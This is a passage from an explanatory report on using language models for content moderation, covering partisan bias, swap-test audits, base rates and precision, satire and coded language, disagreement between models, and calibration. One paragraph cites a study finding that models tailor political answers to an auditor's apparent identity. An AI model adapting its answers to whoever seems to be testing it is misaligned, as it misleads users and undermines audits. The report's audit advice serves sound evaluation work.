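| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Each group of personas was better at spotting abuse aimed at its own side. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern more weakly. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, the left-wing personas flagged more abuse, whoever the target was. Civelli and colleagues suspect that larger models become more partisan, but three text models from two families are too few to establish this. Because every post was hateful, the figures don't show whether the personas would also have flagged fair criticism of their own side.

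IT Brief Australia's *Queensland study finds ideological bias in AI moderation* (2026) correctly reports that the bias appeared without a major drop in headline accuracy. However, the steady accuracy was for general hate speech. The partisan gaps appeared on political posts, where left-wing personas caught 62.8% of the abuse and right-wing personas caught 50.5%.

The experiment shows that anyone who can edit a model's prompt can change which political side it protects, possibly with little effect on the accuracy figures usually reported. The personas were extreme, though, and no sensible platform would tell its model to moderate as a committed partisan. The Queensland team wants neutral arbiters to oversee high-stakes moderation, but the two sides would first have to agree on who is neutral.

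Models can also exaggerate political cues when they aren't given a persona. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how models and experts at AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news, labelled articles as left, centre or right. In 1,424 articles about Donald Trump, warmer coverage pushed the labels to the right. Going from fairly cold to fairly warm coverage moved the experts' labels by 0.135 of a category, GPT-4o mini's by 0.255 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.316. After GPT-4o mini was fine-tuned for the task, its shift fell to 0.158 and its macro F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

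The experts' figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Llama also measured how warm the articles were, which may have inflated the link between warmth and its own labels. But untuned models exaggerated the effects of other partisan subjects too, typically two- to threefold. A model might therefore treat ordinary praise for a candidate as evidence of a partisan motive when a rule mentions such motives, as does the definition of speculation that Wang and colleagues used for election posts. Fine-tuning made the model's labels more like the experts', which is an improvement only if the experts are fair.

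### Equal error rates, unequal flags

Even a model with no political bias can produce results that look biased. Suppose the challenger's supporters and the mayor's supporters post 10,000 items each, and 4% of the posts from the challenger's side violate the rule, compared with 2% from the mayor's side. The model has 90% recall and 98% specificity for both groups.

| | Challenger's supporters | Mayor's supporters |
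|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 400 | 200 |
| Violating posts flagged | 360 | 180 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,600 | 9,800 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 192 | 196 |
| Total flags | 552 | 376 |
| Precision | 65% | 48% |

The model is equally likely to flag an acceptable post from either side, yet both candidates can cite accurate numbers to complain about it. The platform flags the challenger's supporters almost one and a half times as often as the mayor's, but more than half the flags on the mayor's supporters are wrong, compared with about a third of those on the challenger's.

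Resolving either complaint would create a real inequality. To flag 552 posts on each side, the platform would have to flag at least 352 acceptable posts by the mayor's supporters, even if it also caught every violation on that side. To raise precision to 65% for the mayor's side without losing recall, it could wrongly flag only 96 of that side's posts. An acceptable post by a supporter of the challenger would then be twice as likely to be flagged as one by a supporter of the mayor.

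If one side breaks the rule more often and the model makes mistakes, a platform can't treat both sides equally by every measure. Equal error rates are the easiest choice to defend, because an innocent person's risk of being wrongly labelled then doesn't depend on their politics. But they also give both sides a reason to be angry, and neither side can see the error rates from outside the platform.

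Differences in users' behavior may explain why Twitter suspended more Trump supporters than Biden supporters after the 2020 American election. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 users, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

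The researchers then simulated a neutral policy, which suspended people for sharing links to sites that a politically balanced group of ordinary people distrusted. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* reports that this policy also suspended more Republicans than Democrats. The simulation shows that a neutral policy could have suspended more Republicans, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral, so Techdirt goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the determining factor in Twitter's suspensions was "sharing nonsense, not political ideology". Mosleh says that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias "one way or the other". Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that we still don't know exactly why Twitter suspended those users.

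Politicians show a similar difference. In one analysis in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, untrustworthy sites made up 11.3% of the links Republicans posted from 2020 to 2022 and 0.3% of those Democrats posted. These figures describe people who are unusually active in politics, not ordinary voters, and they cover a particular period, so the gap could shrink or reverse.

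The same caution applies to language models. AlDahoul and Zaki note that *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. Comparing average ratings can't show whether the posts were less accurate or the assistants were harder on Republicans.

### Whose reference labels?

If the reference labels favour one side, a model that matches them perfectly will appear to make no errors. Conservatives who distrust fact-checkers therefore have little reason to accept a test that uses fact-checkers' verdicts. The sites that search models cite also have left-leaning audiences, which gives these conservatives another reason for suspicion.

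Fact-checkers also choose what to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that the statements American fact-checkers rated false were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats, and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans, than those they rated true. A statement that mentions Democrats may well come from an opponent, so this doesn't mean that Democrats said more false things. But a model trained on these fact-checks might still learn to associate the word "Democrat" with falsehood, whoever is speaking.

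Mosleh's team tried to answer the objection by asking a balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats, as well as eight fact-checkers, to rate the trustworthiness of news sites. They then repeated the analysis with only the Republicans' ratings. The Trump group had shared more links to low-quality sites by all three sets of ratings. Reason reports that the panel gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as to The New York Times, so it wasn't simply favoring liberal outlets.

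But the panel rated websites, not claims. A disreputable site sometimes publishes a true story, and people may distrust a site only because they have never heard of it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used judgements of individual posts instead. They examined 218,382 Community Notes that users had proposed on English-language posts on X between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% of these were on posts by Republicans. Raters who usually disagree with each other found 19,569 of the notes helpful, and almost 70% of those were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

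If Democratic note writers had been targeting Republicans unfairly, requiring agreement should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. A random sample of posts also showed that Republicans didn't post more than Democrats on X. Renault and colleagues conclude that bias among the raters can't explain the difference. Their result makes it hard to argue that fact-checkers invented the gap. However, volunteers chose which posts to write notes on, and because a note needs agreement to become visible, the method provides the least evidence about the claims that the two sides dispute.

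A platform could build that limit into its own tests by asking people from each side to label the same political posts, and using a label as the reference only when most of both groups agree on it. Posts without that agreement have no reference label that both sides would accept, so the platform shouldn't count the model's answers on them as right or wrong. It could also publish the share of such posts to show how much of the debate its accuracy figure doesn't cover.

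### How to run a swap test on a live system

A swap test runs a post through the system several times, changing only a detail that shouldn't affect the label. It doesn't need reference labels because the correct label, whatever it is, should be the same each time.

The tester starts with real posts from both sides and removes anything that identifies the author. The sample should include many posts with scores near the threshold, because a post that scores 0.01 will stay unflagged whichever profile is attached to it. Some posts are implausible when attributed to someone else. Yeste and colleagues found that at least 46% of their posts were implausible under one or more of the three leaders, for instance because only Sánchez could speak for the government. The tester can keep such posts but should report their results separately, because the model may be reacting to the mismatch between the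 post and the profile.

Each post then needs a version with no party in the author's profile, one with party A and one with party B. Two more versions differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the author's star sign, to show how much the labels vary for no good reason. The last version says that fact-checkers rated two of the author's earlier posts false. If the system is supposed to consider an author's record and this version has no effect, the test may also be too insensitive to detect a party effect.

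AlDahoul and Zaki used both of these checks when they varied people's jobs, and the second was useful. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed their one-word verdicts when the poster had a bad record, but their ratings on a 100-point scale did change. A tester who looked only at the verdicts could have missed a real effect, so it is better to record the ratings too.

The platform should run the versions on a copy of the live system, so that the test doesn't affect anyone's posts. The copy needs the same prompt, threshold and first-stage classifier. Each version needs a separate request. In Loi's first audit, the model was usually given all the versions in one conversation, so its earlier ratings may have influenced the later ones. A party's name in the prompt could also change which documents the system retrieves. Running the test once with live search and once with the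 same documents for every version would show where any difference arises.

The prompt shouldn't mention a test or hint at the tester's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put the same political questions to models after introductions such as "As a progressive Democrat" and "As a conservative Republican". As its title suggests, an audit may measure how a model adapts its answers to the auditor's apparent identity.

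Suppose the test uses 2,000 posts. The system flags 46 of them only when the author belongs to party A and 22 only when the author belongs to party B. It treats the rest the same for both parties. Party A therefore has 24 more posts flagged, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If party made no difference, the 68 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 200 tests. With 200 posts and the same rates, there would be only about seven changes, too few to tell whether party matters. The tester should also compare the 68 with the number of labels that changed with the star sign. If that number is also about 68 but the changes split evenly, then party affects about as many labels as star sign does, but its effect mostly goes against party A.

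The platform should also break the results down by subject, because a system that is harsher on one party over immigration and on the other over taxes could show no difference overall. Loi's results suggest this could happen, since the gap between CODEPINK and the College Republicans depended on the argument. The platform should choose the subjects and calculations before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick the breakdown that looks best.

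A platform that tests its labels and finds no political bias still has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, and preferably after every edit to the prompt. AlDahoul and Zaki found that two models built from the same base reacted differently to people's jobs after different training.

Changing the profile also can't reveal a bias against the way one side writes. A model may recognise a party's supporters by their slogans, their dialect or the subjects they care about. To check for this, the platform can take a random sample of posts from each side, have a politically mixed panel pick out the acceptable ones, and compare the share of those that the system flags. That takes far more work than a swap test. If the system flagged 2% of one side's acceptable posts and 3% of the other's, the panel would have to find nearly 4,000 acceptable posts from each side to give the platform an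 80% chance of detecting the difference.

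## Which posts do language models misread?

Models misread some kinds of post whichever side wrote them, including satire, which is often false on purpose, and genuine photographs with the wrong caption. The words or pixels in these posts don't determine what they mean, so the model has to guess. Researchers have measured most of these mistakes on hate speech, where the same words can also break a rule or be harmless, depending on how the writer uses them.

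### Satire and irony

Someone might post, "The mayor has kindly moved east-side voting to Wednesday, so nobody has to queue on Tuesday." Neighbours who have followed the row over polling stations will recognise a bitter joke, but a model that applies the rule against false statements about voting will flag it. The flag is defensible, because a reader who misses the joke might turn up on the wrong day.

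*FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting viral misinformation, explains that satire and misinformation are easy to confuse because both tend to use emotional language, villains and claims that nobody can disprove. They differ in the writer's intent. The tool scores texts for irony and marks the high scorers as uncertain, but it cannot tell which of them are jokes. A large language model may recognise a famous satirical website, but that won't help it identify a joke between neighbours.

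Satire was also the hardest category in the test that Wang and colleagues ran on posts about the 2024 American election. Panels of three models found, on average, only 49% of the posts that most crowd workers had called satire. But the workers barely agreed with each other about satire. Pairs of workers scored 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, while pairs of models scored 0.53. Some of the posts the models missed may not have been satire. Still, a platform that exempts satire from its rules relies on the model to spot it, so any satire the model misses could become a false positive.

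### Quoting a lie to rebut it

A language model can misread a post that repeats a false claim about voting in order to correct it, such as "A leaflet on my street says the polls close at noon. They close at eight." A model that gives too little weight to the second sentence will flag the post, even though its author is trying to help.

Older models very often misread posts that condemn hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for three of them on HateCheck, a set of short posts that each test one ability. On posts that quote hate in order to condemn it, Llama 3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. On posts that condemn hate without quoting it, the error rates fell to 80%, 69% and 42% respectively. Current models may do much better.

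The problem occurs with real posts as well as artificial test posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They examined the harmless tweets that established hate speech classifiers had scored as most hateful. Many were merely rude. Most of the others quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context or unusual spelling.

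Classifiers can also mistake abuse for condemnation of abuse. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple classifiers on 144 posts in mixed Hindi and English, half abusive and half condemning abuse. It hid the slurs, so the classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words, such as the Hindi for "wrong" or "stop". The best one flagged none of the 72 posts that condemned abuse, but it missed 14 of the 72 abusive ones. A platform that instructs its model not to flag quotations should therefore count the additional violations the model misses as well as the false positives it avoids.

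Language models are especially likely to make this error with journalists and researchers who cover propaganda, because they have to repeat the claims they write about. An article about the fake Burke Institute has to describe its "Sovereignty Index". Whether the article promotes the index or exposes it may become clear only in the third paragraph, which a model won't have if it receives just the headline and a preview.

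### Coded language

Coded language poses the opposite problem, because harmless-looking words carry a harmful meaning. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and referred to Jews only by a juice box emoji. CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, offers the video as an example and does not estimate how often models miss such posts. To interpret the emoji correctly, a model must have learned a convention that may be only a few months old, and it must also recognize ordinary uses, such as a parent's post about a packed lunch.

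Models differ in how they balance missed posts against false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), whose title translates a coded phrase from Chinese restaurant reviews, tested how well several models detect such phrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also flagged more ordinary ones. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score.

Better instructions help a little. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt containing a new description of the general ways people disguise meaning. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, the new description raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points over the best existing description, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.9.

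Even a perfect detector of coded language would not reliably identify wrongdoing. Firoozfar and colleagues note that people use codes to avoid surveillance as well as moderation, so a dissident may have good reason to use a nickname for the president.

### Coverage is not accuracy

Meta says its systems cover languages used by 98% of people online and can adapt to "regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". But a language model will return a label for a post in almost any language, including one it reads poorly.

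Independent tests give reason to doubt that accuracy keeps up. Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective, a long-established scoring service from Google, was the best available hate speech classifier in each of eight languages. The table gives its average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds. A perfect ranking of the tweets would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.003, the average share of tweets that were hateful.

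| Language | Average precision |
|---|---|
| French | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 |
| German | 0.12 |
| English | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.02 |

Perspective covers all eight languages, but its score for French is about fifteen times its score for Turkish. Hateful tweets weren't unusually rare in Turkish, where the researchers found 151 in their random sample, compared with 58 in English. Poor results in smaller languages are usually attributed to a shortage of training data, since a model that has read little Turkish slang can't tell a threat from a joke. There must be other causes too, because English has more training data than any other language and still came fifth.

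These scores are not Meta's, and Perspective is not a large language model. Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, which found much of the hate but with very low precision. They report that performance was particularly poor outside the European languages. There is less evidence on political claims, but it also suggests that models do worse in some languages. In Shah's experiment with damaged fact-checks, described earlier, a small model did almost three times as well on undamaged Romanian claims after machine translation into English.

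A model's labels can also be less reliable for some speakers of a language than for others. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that cues to a speaker's linguistic identity could flip a model's hate speech label, and that how often this happened varied by ethnicity. Larger models were less affected. Models may also misread people who mix two languages in a sentence, as many Hindi speakers do with English, more often than the figures for either language suggest.

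Teams that use models across languages can check the answers by hand, concentrating on the languages where they expect the most errors. *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* (Hul, 2025) describes a project that did this while labelling disinformation in eight languages. Its researchers focused on the less common ones.

### True pictures, false captions

Someone photographs a padlocked polling station in August, while the building is being painted, and posts the picture on election day with the words "This morning. They don't want us to vote." The photograph is genuine, so software that looks for AI-generated images will correctly find nothing. The post is false because the caption misrepresents the photograph, and to detect that, a model needs to know when and where the photograph was taken. A search for earlier copies sometimes shows this, but it may find nothing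 if nobody has published the picture before.

Chatbots have a poor record with pictures and videos, which accounted for most of the errors on Full Fact's list.

Good results on other kinds of image can mislead, because a model could do very well on them and still fail on the padlock. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images. On a random sample, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. But the labels covered matters such as nudity, gore and threats, which a person can usually recognise from the post itself. The team judged each post in isolation and acknowledges that fact-checking would require outside sources.

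The test also left out video, where a cut can mislead as a caption can. If the mayor says, "My opponent claims I will close nine polling stations," a clip that starts at "I will" contains only genuine footage and the mayor's real voice. Even a perfect transcript of the clip would mislead, because the words "My opponent claims" are only in the full recording.

### One post, several possible labels

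Whether a post is misread will often depend on which model the platform uses, as well as on the post itself.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, generated more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful, and gave them to seven moderation systems. The sentences about each of 125 groups were identical except for the group's name. Here are four systems' average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups:

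| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Part of the difference is a matter of scale, so a platform could get similar decisions from Perspective and DeepSeek by setting a lower threshold for Perspective. But no threshold would remove the contrast in the last row, where OpenAI's service scores the same insult far higher when it is aimed at Christians. The systems also differ in what they count as hateful. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service flagged slurs even in compliments, while the others' decisions seemed to depend on the sentence's overall sentiment. All these systems date from early 2025 or earlier.

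More recently, Majumdar and colleagues found that models given the same Bluesky policy mostly agreed, and that 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the policy text became more or less detailed. These results are less reassuring than they seem, because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules. In a sample of 1,000, more decisions would change with the level of detail (40 to 50) than there would be violations (27).

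*Beyond Binary Detection*, a 2026 study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, found the same pattern on a larger scale. It used GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had performed about equally well on posts labelled by people. Across the whole collection, the two models gave the same answer on almost 98% of posts, nearly all of which were acceptable. But they agreed on only 1,730 (35%) of the 4,883 posts that at least one of them flagged.

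Rewording the instructions can have a similar effect. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models on XSTest, a benchmark that includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous. A paraphrase of the instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's false positive rate from 97% to 49%. Just swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it to 33%. The paraphrase barely affected two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. But on a different benchmark, Gemma went from flagging too much to missing 46% of violations when the letters were swapped. Hul found that the same model could occasionally give a slightly different answer for the same post even when nothing had changed.

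In their playlist experiment, Palla and colleagues also found that systems with about the same overall accuracy disagreed about individual cases. They call this "predictive multiplicity".

An accuracy test gives a platform no reason to prefer one such system to another, so the platform will choose by price, speed or habit. If a platform had used GPT-4o on the cancer posts, 1,203 people would have had a post flagged that Gemini would not have flagged. If it had used Gemini, a different 1,950 people would have had a post flagged that GPT-4o would not have. The difference would have come from the platform's choice of model, which these people knew nothing about, rather than from anything they wrote.

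Some of these disagreements have no right answer. When two models disagreed about a Bluesky post, Majumdar and colleagues found that they tended to cite different parts of the policy, such as the definition of rudeness and its exceptions. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, they agreed with each other in only 40% of the disputes over whether a post was rude or acceptable. A platform can find such posts cheaply by running two models, or one model with two wordings of the policy, and would struggle to justify removing a post whose label changes between them.

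### When does a vote among models help?

Taking the majority answer from several models can reduce errors, but it helps less when the models fail on the same posts. If three models each label 80% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, because two models seldom fail on the same post. If all three fail on exactly the same posts, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the platform pays for three models without any gain in accuracy.

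*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives a formula for the cases in between:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones. Adding more votes hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth about 3.3.

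Different models tend to get the same things wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer and among the more accurate models. A platform that picks the three most accurate models may therefore be picking three that make similar mistakes.

The effect can be large enough to make a vote less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting offers no way to identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Legal questions are very different from social media posts, and including weaker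 models also lowered the vote's accuracy.

On the election posts, Wang and colleagues found that a panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, usually matched the crowd workers somewhat more closely than a single model did, especially when the three came from different companies. On speculation, however, Llama 3.1 8B alone beat every panel. Panels of five did slightly worse than panels of three.

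The study of cancer posts used a stricter rule and kept only the 1,730 posts that both models had flagged. Requiring unanimity probably reduces false positives but misses more violations. It offers little protection against the errors described above, because they often occur when no model has the necessary information. For example, three models that all lack the date of the padlock photograph can agree that the caption is true.

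### Old posts and new wording

Firoozfar and colleagues describe users who routinely invent new expressions to avoid a label. Some are ordinary people who fear that a model will misunderstand a sensitive subject.

Accuracy tests mostly use old posts, whose writers were not trying to get past the model being tested. Once a platform starts to remove posts or reduce their reach, writers can learn from each decision which wording to avoid. Recall should therefore fall after launch, and a score from last year's posts will overstate it. It is unclear how fast recall falls, and the rate probably varies a great deal, since a paid operator has far more reason to adapt than someone who misread a list of polling stations.

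A platform can track the decline by having people label a fresh random sample of posts every few weeks. The sample has to include posts the model didn't flag, because those include every post whose new wording evaded detection.

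## What does a small error rate do across billions of posts?

Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and 1% of them break its rules. A language model flags 90% of the violating posts (its recall) and leaves 95% of the acceptable ones alone (its specificity). About 85% of its flags would be wrong, even though it does better than many of the models described so far.

One million posts violate the rules, and the model flags 900,000 of them. The other 99 million are acceptable, and it flags 5% of those, which is 4.95 million. It therefore flags 5.85 million posts in total, and only 15% of them are violations. The same calculation works for any model:

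precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all posts that are violating and flagged, here 0.009. The denominator adds to this the share that are acceptable but flagged, here 0.0495.

When violations are rare, specificity matters far more than recall. Even if the model caught every violating post, its precision would rise only to 17%. Small gains in specificity do much more:

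| Specificity | Acceptable posts flagged per day | All posts flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,950,000 | 5,850,000 | 15% |
| 99% | 990,000 | 1,890,000 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 99,000 | 999,000 | 90% |

A base rate of 1% is also high for a single rule. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up about 0.2% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and nudity and sexual activity less than 0.1%. These are shares of views rather than posts, so they are only a rough guide. False claims about how to vote are probably rarer still for most of the year. If they rose to 1% of posts in election week and fell to 0.1% by spring, the precision of the same model, with 99.9% specificity, would fall from 90% to 47%.

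### Why balanced tests hide this

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of violating and acceptable posts. On 500 of each, the model above would flag 450 violating posts and 25 acceptable ones, so its precision would be 95%, compared with 15% on the platform. Accuracy would not reveal this drop. It would rise from 92.5% on the benchmark to almost 95% on the platform, because nearly all posts there are acceptable and the model flags few of them.

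Researchers have good reason to balance their tests. *Safety-Flag* points out that a test containing only harmful content rewards a model that flags everything. With a realistic mix, researchers would also need 10,000 posts to get 100 violations. Balanced tests do no harm if researchers publish recall and specificity separately, because a platform can then put its own base rate into the formula.

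*Safety-Flag* reports, for example, that GPT-5.4 mini caught about 81% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, was 89% on the balanced test but would be less than 8% if only 1% of posts were harmful. The second figure is probably too low, since some of the harmless test items were included because they sound dangerous, and most real posts are less confusing.

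The best choice of model can also depend on how much of the content is harmful. OLMo 2 7B had one of the worst overall scores because it missed 54% of the harmful items. But it rarely flagged harmless ones, so *Safety-Flag* ranks it above the other open models when no more than 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad. Under those conditions, though, flagging nothing would be even better. When 1% of content is harmful, it would produce about a tenth as many errors as OLMo.

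### Meta's two percentages

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in three months, "less than 0.1% was removed incorrectly". That rate allows for up to 200 million wrongful removals for every 200 billion posts.

The actual number seems to have been well below that ceiling. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives Meta's estimates for the quarter as at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day in total.

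The same Meta report puts the precision of removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was a mistake. This is consistent with the 0.1% figure, which measures mistaken removals as a share of everything people posted rather than of what Meta removed. The last row of the table above shows almost the same two rates, with 99,000 wrongful removals making up 0.099% of all posts and 9.9% of removals.

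The share of all posts removed by mistake roughly measures a user's chance of losing an ordinary post, but it is a poor measure of how careful Meta is when it removes something. If extra harmless posts doubled the total, the 0.1% would halve even though just as many people lost posts by mistake. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of enforcement, and it has improved. Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two out of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. By the end of the first half of 2026, average precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

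Even a precision of 91% may not apply to political posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that overall precision mostly reflects the rules Meta enforces most often. On Facebook, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content that involve violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million political posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore calculates precision separately for different kinds of harm before it adds up the mistakes, but its headline figures combine all the rules.

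The count of wrongful removals also leaves out acceptable posts that Meta ranks lower without removing them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers apply Meta's own policies to decide whether a removal was correct, with a third reviewer sometimes settling a disagreement between two others. Because the reviewers judge posts by those policies, they can find cases where a rule was misapplied but not whether the rule itself is unfair.

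### Setting a threshold from costs

In the main example, the model flags 5.5 acceptable posts for every violation it catches. Acting on every flag makes sense only if missing a violation is at least 5.5 times as bad as acting against an acceptable post. Few people would accept that ratio for removing political posts. The platform can do better by acting only on the posts most likely to violate the rule.

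Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way to choose the cut-off, which is to pick whichever option has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a post violates the rule, C_FP the cost of acting against an acceptable post (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of leaving a violating one alone (a false negative). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

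p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 0.1.

The formula is simple, but someone has to set the costs and decide whose losses count. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide when a moderation model should hand a case to a person. It estimates the cost of a mistake from the business a company would lose when customers left, which is sensible for a company protecting its revenue. But a retired teacher who loses a post about polling stations will probably stay on Facebook because the neighbours are there, so by this measure the mistake costs almost nothing. If platforms published their cost ratios, people could at least dispute specific numbers.

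### Are the scores reliable enough?

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the posts scored 0.9 violate the policy. If only 60% do, four in ten removals at that score will be wrongful, when the platform meant to accept one in ten.

A model calibrated on a balanced test, where half the posts are violations, won't be calibrated on a live platform where violations are rare. On the test, a score of 0.9 means that there are nine violating posts for every acceptable one with that score. If only 1% of the platform's posts are violations, there are nine violating posts for every 99 acceptable ones with the same score, so only about 8% of them are violations. To be 90% sure, the platform would need a score of about 0.999. It can avoid this problem by calibrating the model on a random sample of its own posts, but the sample has to be large because so few of them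 will be violations.

Many models are badly calibrated even before the base rate changes. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. For the six general-purpose open models in *Safety-Flag*, the calibration error ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and all six were overconfident.

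Temperature scaling, a fairly simple correction, cut the error in the confidence scores to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant, which engineers choose using labelled examples. It doesn't change any labels or the order in which the model ranks posts by confidence. *Safety-Flag* fitted the constant on balanced data, so a platform would have to fit its own.

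Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Safety-Flag* these stated confidences were better calibrated than the scores, but other results are discouraging:

- Small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, according to earlier work cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).
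- In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answers to trivia questions bunched so tightly at the top that any threshold low enough to accept some answers let in many false ones.
- *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found a calibration error of 23.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims. Combining the model's internal certainty with how consistently it reasoned reduced this to 12.9.

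Asking a model to reason before it answers may not help. Bachar and colleagues found that reasoning inflated models' confidence in moderation tasks and worsened their calibration. This fits the Meta team's observation that scores move towards 0 or 1 once a model has written out its reasoning.

The best recent result comes from *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and common misconceptions. The calibration error was about 0.02 without search and 0.01 with it. But the test was easy, and the model with search got 93 of the 95 claims right. A model that assigned 98% confidence to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on such a test, even though its scores couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

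Yang also built a version that could answer "uncertain". It did so for six claims and got two of the other 89 wrong, the same number of errors as the version that had to answer everything. This gives no evidence that the model abstained on the claims it was more likely to get wrong. It doesn't show that abstaining is useless either, because the test was small and the two systems used different tools.

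A platform that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers most needs a model that is less confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* tested for this by setting aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident. For Gemma 2 9B, the error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest, but for OLMo it fell only from 32% to 25%. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error of the six models, so a platform that chose by calibration alone could get a model that is wrong on about a quarter of the items it is more confident about.

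### Matching the action to the certainty

The formula also gives a reason to set a different threshold for each action. The costs in this table are invented:

| Action | What a mistake does | Wrongful action compared with a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the post lower | Fewer people see an acceptable post | Equally bad | 0.50 |
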